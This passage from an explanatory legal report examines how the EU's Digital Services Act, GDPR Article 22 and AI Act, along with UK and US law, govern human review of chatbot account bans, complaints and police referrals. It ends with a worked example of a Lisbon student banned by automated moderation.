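Article 17 requires a hosting service to give reasons when it suspends an account because the user's content is illegal or breaks its terms. The reasons must include the facts behind the decision, the rule applied, the ways to challenge the decision, and whether software detected the content or made the decision. The service must give the user these reasons by the day the restriction starts. Removals of deceptive bulk advertising are exempt, and this exemption could cover many of the fake accounts among Anthropic's 11.4 million bans. The article also doesn't cover bans for using Claude from an unsupported country, because those bans aren't based on content.

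Whether a chatbot is a hosting service isn't settled. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argues that ChatGPT's search function is one because it stores users' feedback to personalise results. Saved conversations and uploaded files seem a better basis for the classification, since the company stores them for the user.

Article 20 requires an online platform to let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a moderation decision. Qualified staff must supervise how complaints are decided, and the platform may not decide them "solely on the basis of automated means". If a complaint shows that the original decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it. Small companies are exempt.

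Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024) that a person need not read every complaint if people supervise the system as a whole. They point to the Act's preamble, which requires human review of complaint "systems" rather than of each complaint. They would have a smaller, better-paid team study representative samples and correct the software, because overworked reviewers tend to approve whatever the software decided. They make an exception for people who lose an account, who they think should generally be able to talk to a human.

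This may well be the better policy, but it's a strained reading of the text. Article 20 applies the ban on purely automated means to "decisions", and it's difficult to see how a decision on a complaint that only software has read could comply. The practical objection is also weaker than it sounds. At five minutes per complaint, TikTok's 15.4 million complaints in half a year would occupy about 1,200 full-time reviewers, which is expensive but possible for a company of that size.

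Article 15 requires nearly all intermediary services to publish a yearly report on their moderation, with indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools, but it sets no accuracy target. If blocking a chatbot's answer isn't content moderation, the company doesn't have to publish the error rate of the classifier that blocks answers, which would be the most useful figure for users.

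### A European duty to report threats

Article 18 requires a hosting service to tell the police or the courts promptly when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The duty covers crimes that have happened, are happening or are "likely to take place".

Article 18 doesn't require the threat to be imminent, so if ChatGPT is a hosting service, OpenAI's own test for a referral could be too narrow for Europe. Under Article 18, the staff who debated the Tumbler Ridge case would have had to ask whether the messages raised a suspicion that a crime was likely, a test that is easier to meet than OpenAI's.

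Article 18 doesn't specify whether a classifier's flag makes a company "aware". If only human review counts, a company can reduce its reporting duties by reviewing less, which is a poor incentive. If a flag counts, the police could receive thousands of false reports for every real one. A sensible compromise would require the company to review content with a high-scoring flag, but Article 18 doesn't provide for that, and Article 8 rules out any general duty to monitor users.

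### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a *very large online search engine*, a category for search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can search the web.

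OpenAI has four months from notification to comply. The Commission gives the deadline as January 2027, while PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) put it at the end of December. OpenAI will then have to:

- assess the risks its service poses to users' rights, health and safety, at least once a year and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on them;
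- take reasonable steps to reduce those risks;
- pay for a yearly independent audit and set up an independent compliance team;
- give regulators and approved researchers access to data;
- publish a database of the advertisements it shows;
- publish its moderation report every six months instead of every year.

This list omits the complaint rules in Article 20 because they apply to online platforms, and being a very large search engine doesn't make a service an online platform. Designation therefore gives a banned ChatGPT user no new right to have a person decide an appeal. Some parts of ChatGPT, such as its public store of custom chatbots, look more like a platform, so the complaint rules could apply to them. Very large platforms must also break down their accuracy figures by language, but search engines don't have to, so OpenAI needn't disclose whether its filters work worse in Latvian than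 in English.

The new duties could still affect human oversight indirectly. OpenAI's risk assessment has to consider its moderation systems and their effect on freedom of expression, so wrongful blocks count as well as missed harms. Possible remedies include changing how the company makes moderation decisions and what resources it gives to moderation. The Commission could use these requirements to press OpenAI for more reviewers, and it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) notes that the duty to assess risks before a launch may be especially demanding for AI companies because their products change quickly.

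Commentators disagree about how far these duties apply to ordinary conversation. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* reports that a request to list election candidates should be covered, while a conversation about whom to vote for may not be. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, reply that OpenAI must also assess "related systems", and that the chat function may be one. This seems right, since the same model produces both kinds of answer and a user can ask for both in one message.

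The law exempts companies from liability for hosting information that users provided, whatever the service is called, and designation only adds duties. The Next Web therefore overstates the label's importance when it argues that calling ChatGPT a platform would have shielded OpenAI from liability. But the label might have helped OpenAI argue that a model's answers are users' content.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

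For a banned user, the most useful rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It applies when a company uses personal data to make a decision about someone solely by automated means, and the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. The company may do this only if the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

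A blocked answer or a fallback is very unlikely to be significant enough. A ban may be, especially for someone who keeps years of work in the account or needs it to earn a living. A report that no person has checked could also count, because it can lead to a police search, though a law will sometimes authorise such a report.

Four court rulings help to show how this might apply to a ban:

- In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a company that sells moderation scores could be making the decision when an app bans people largely on the basis of those scores.
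- In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of how her data had led to the result, in terms she could understand. A complicated formula wouldn't do, and a claim of trade secrecy had to go to a regulator or court to be weighed.
- In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved, but the court wasn't satisfied that their part was more than symbolic.
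- In 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled for Danny Mekić, whose visibility X had restricted after its software wrongly connected one of his posts with child sexual exploitation. The court treated this as an automated decision that significantly affected him. In a parallel case it found that X had also broken the DSA's rules on giving reasons and providing a usable point of contact.

The Mekić case is the closest to chatbot moderation, but it concerned a man who used his social media account professionally. A court might take a different view of someone who used a free chatbot for recipes and could quickly open an account with a competitor.

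A company may also argue that its bans aren't solely automated. OpenAI uses people to judge individual violations, which would probably take a ban outside Article 22 if they really consider each case. European regulators' guidance requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and a company whose reviewers each confirm 500 flags an hour would have a weak defence.

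The GDPR also gives extra protection to data about health and sex life, including chats about depression or sexuality. A company can base a solely automated decision on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. It can't rely on the decision being necessary for a contract. An automatic ban based on messages about self-harm would therefore be hard to justify.

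Companies that comply with the DSA must still comply with the GDPR. *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025), a draft from the board of EU privacy regulators (EDPB), states that the DSA's complaint and suspension rules leave users' GDPR rights intact. The draft also suggests that companies searching for illegal content on their own initiative should avoid automated decisions with legal effects, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB issues guidelines on GDPR-DSA tension for platforms* (2025).

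In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of a package called the *digital omnibus*. The proposal would have clarified that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it instead, which would have helped companies defend automatic bans. But *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that the member states' first compromise text appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. A revised text in May restated people's right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. The privacy half of the package was still under negotiation that month, and the existing Article 22 applies until an amendment takes effect.

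### Why the AI Act mostly doesn't apply

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act contains the most detailed description of human oversight in any of these laws. The supplier of a high-risk AI system must design it so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output;
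- stop the system safely.

A separate article requires whoever uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary training, competence and authority. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These are good requirements for a team that reviews bans, though being aware of automation bias is easier than resisting it. But they apply only to high-risk systems, which are either safety parts in regulated products, such as medical devices, or systems with a listed use. Legance's *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026) summarises the list as covering areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement. Moderating a chatbot isn't on the list. The category depends on what the system is for, so a moderation system isn't high-risk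 just because a ban can take away someone's livelihood.

The list could cover some uses of the same software, such as a university using a chatbot's flags to catch cheating in exams, an employer using them to decide whom to dismiss, or police using a classifier to judge how likely someone is to commit a crime. It probably doesn't cover OpenAI's decision to refer a user to the police, because the company isn't acting for the police when it reviews the account.

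Article 14 does not yet apply even to those uses. The AI half of the omnibus postponed its start date for them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) records the Council's final approval on 29 June. The same law bans "nudification" apps. If such a ban had applied to Grok at the end of 2025, it would have helped the people pictured more than a right to have someone review the images.

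### The United Kingdom

The UK had the same Article 22 as the EU until February 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the rules. Companies can now make significant automated decisions on most of the usual legal grounds if they tell the person about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as data about health.

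The new rules treat a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so a token approval doesn't count. The change has a limited effect on someone banned from a chatbot, because users in both the EU and the UK can ask for a person to review the ban. However, a company in the EU must fit the ban into one of the three exceptions, which a company in the UK usually doesn't have to do.

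The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services where users share content to accept complaints from users suspended over content the service judged illegal, but it doesn't require a person to decide those complaints. A private conversation with a chatbot may fall outside these rules because no other user sees it.

### The United States

The US has no general equivalent of Article 22. A company can usually ban a user for any reason its terms allow, and Section 230, a federal law, protects it from many lawsuits over removing material in good faith. California's new rules on automated decisions, which companies must comply with from January 2027, cover areas such as jobs, housing, credit and health care, but not the loss of a chatbot account.

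In the United States, legal duties mostly concern particular harms. Federal law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible after they learn of it. Large providers can be fined up to $850,000 for a first knowing failure to report. Providers don't have to search for the material, and no one has to look at a file before the provider reports it, although *Wilson* can make it harder for the police to use a report that no one has checked.

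Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. It gives the person who posted the image no right of appeal. The short deadline encourages companies to remove images before investigating, which is probably right for these images because delay does so much damage.

Laws on *companion chatbots*, which can keep up a relationship with a user, took effect in New York in November 2025 and in California in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a message that directs them to a crisis service. California's law also lets people sue if a violation harms them.

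Neither law requires a human to read the conversation or contact anyone. Both require roughly the response that failed in Adam Raine's case. California's reporting rules, which start in July 2027, should at least show how often chatbots give that response.

### A banned student in Lisbon

Suppose the student with the toxin lives in Lisbon and pays for ChatGPT. In February 2027, software closes the account after a series of biology questions that no person has reviewed. The student has a letter from the lab explaining the work.

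The GDPR helps the student most. They can ask OpenAI to have a person reconsider the ban, and they can send in the letter and contest the decision. They can also request a copy of their personal data and an understandable explanation of how it led to the ban. OpenAI normally has a month to respond, or up to three months if the request is complex, so a thesis deadline could easily pass first. The company may reply that losing access to a chatbot isn't significant enough for Article 22 to apply. The student has a fairly good counterargument, that the account was paid and full of thesis notes, but could still lose. The right to a copy of the data applies whether or not Article 22 does.

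If OpenAI refuses, the student can complain to the Portuguese data protection authority, which would normally involve its Irish counterpart because OpenAI's main European office is in Ireland. They can also go to court.

The DSA entitles the student to a point of contact that doesn't rely only on automated tools, but it doesn't require that the person who replies be able to reopen an account. If ChatGPT counts as a hosting service, OpenAI must also explain which rule the student broke and whether software made the decision. The student can complain about a breach of either duty to Portugal's digital services regulator, which would pass the complaint to Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator.

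The student probably can't demand that qualified staff supervise the decision on their complaint, or take the ban to an outside dispute body, because those rights belong to users of online platforms. If the student had published a custom chatbot about lab safety and OpenAI had removed it from the public store, they might have a stronger right to a human decision about the chatbot than about their own account.

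ChatGPT's designation doesn't entitle the student to demand anything personally, although a researcher with access to OpenAI's data might discover that the company was banning toxicologists unusually often. The AI Act doesn't help the student either, because the software that closed the account isn't a high-risk system.

None of these laws guarantees that the student will get the account back, since a reviewer could accept the letter as genuine and still uphold the ban under OpenAI's own rules.
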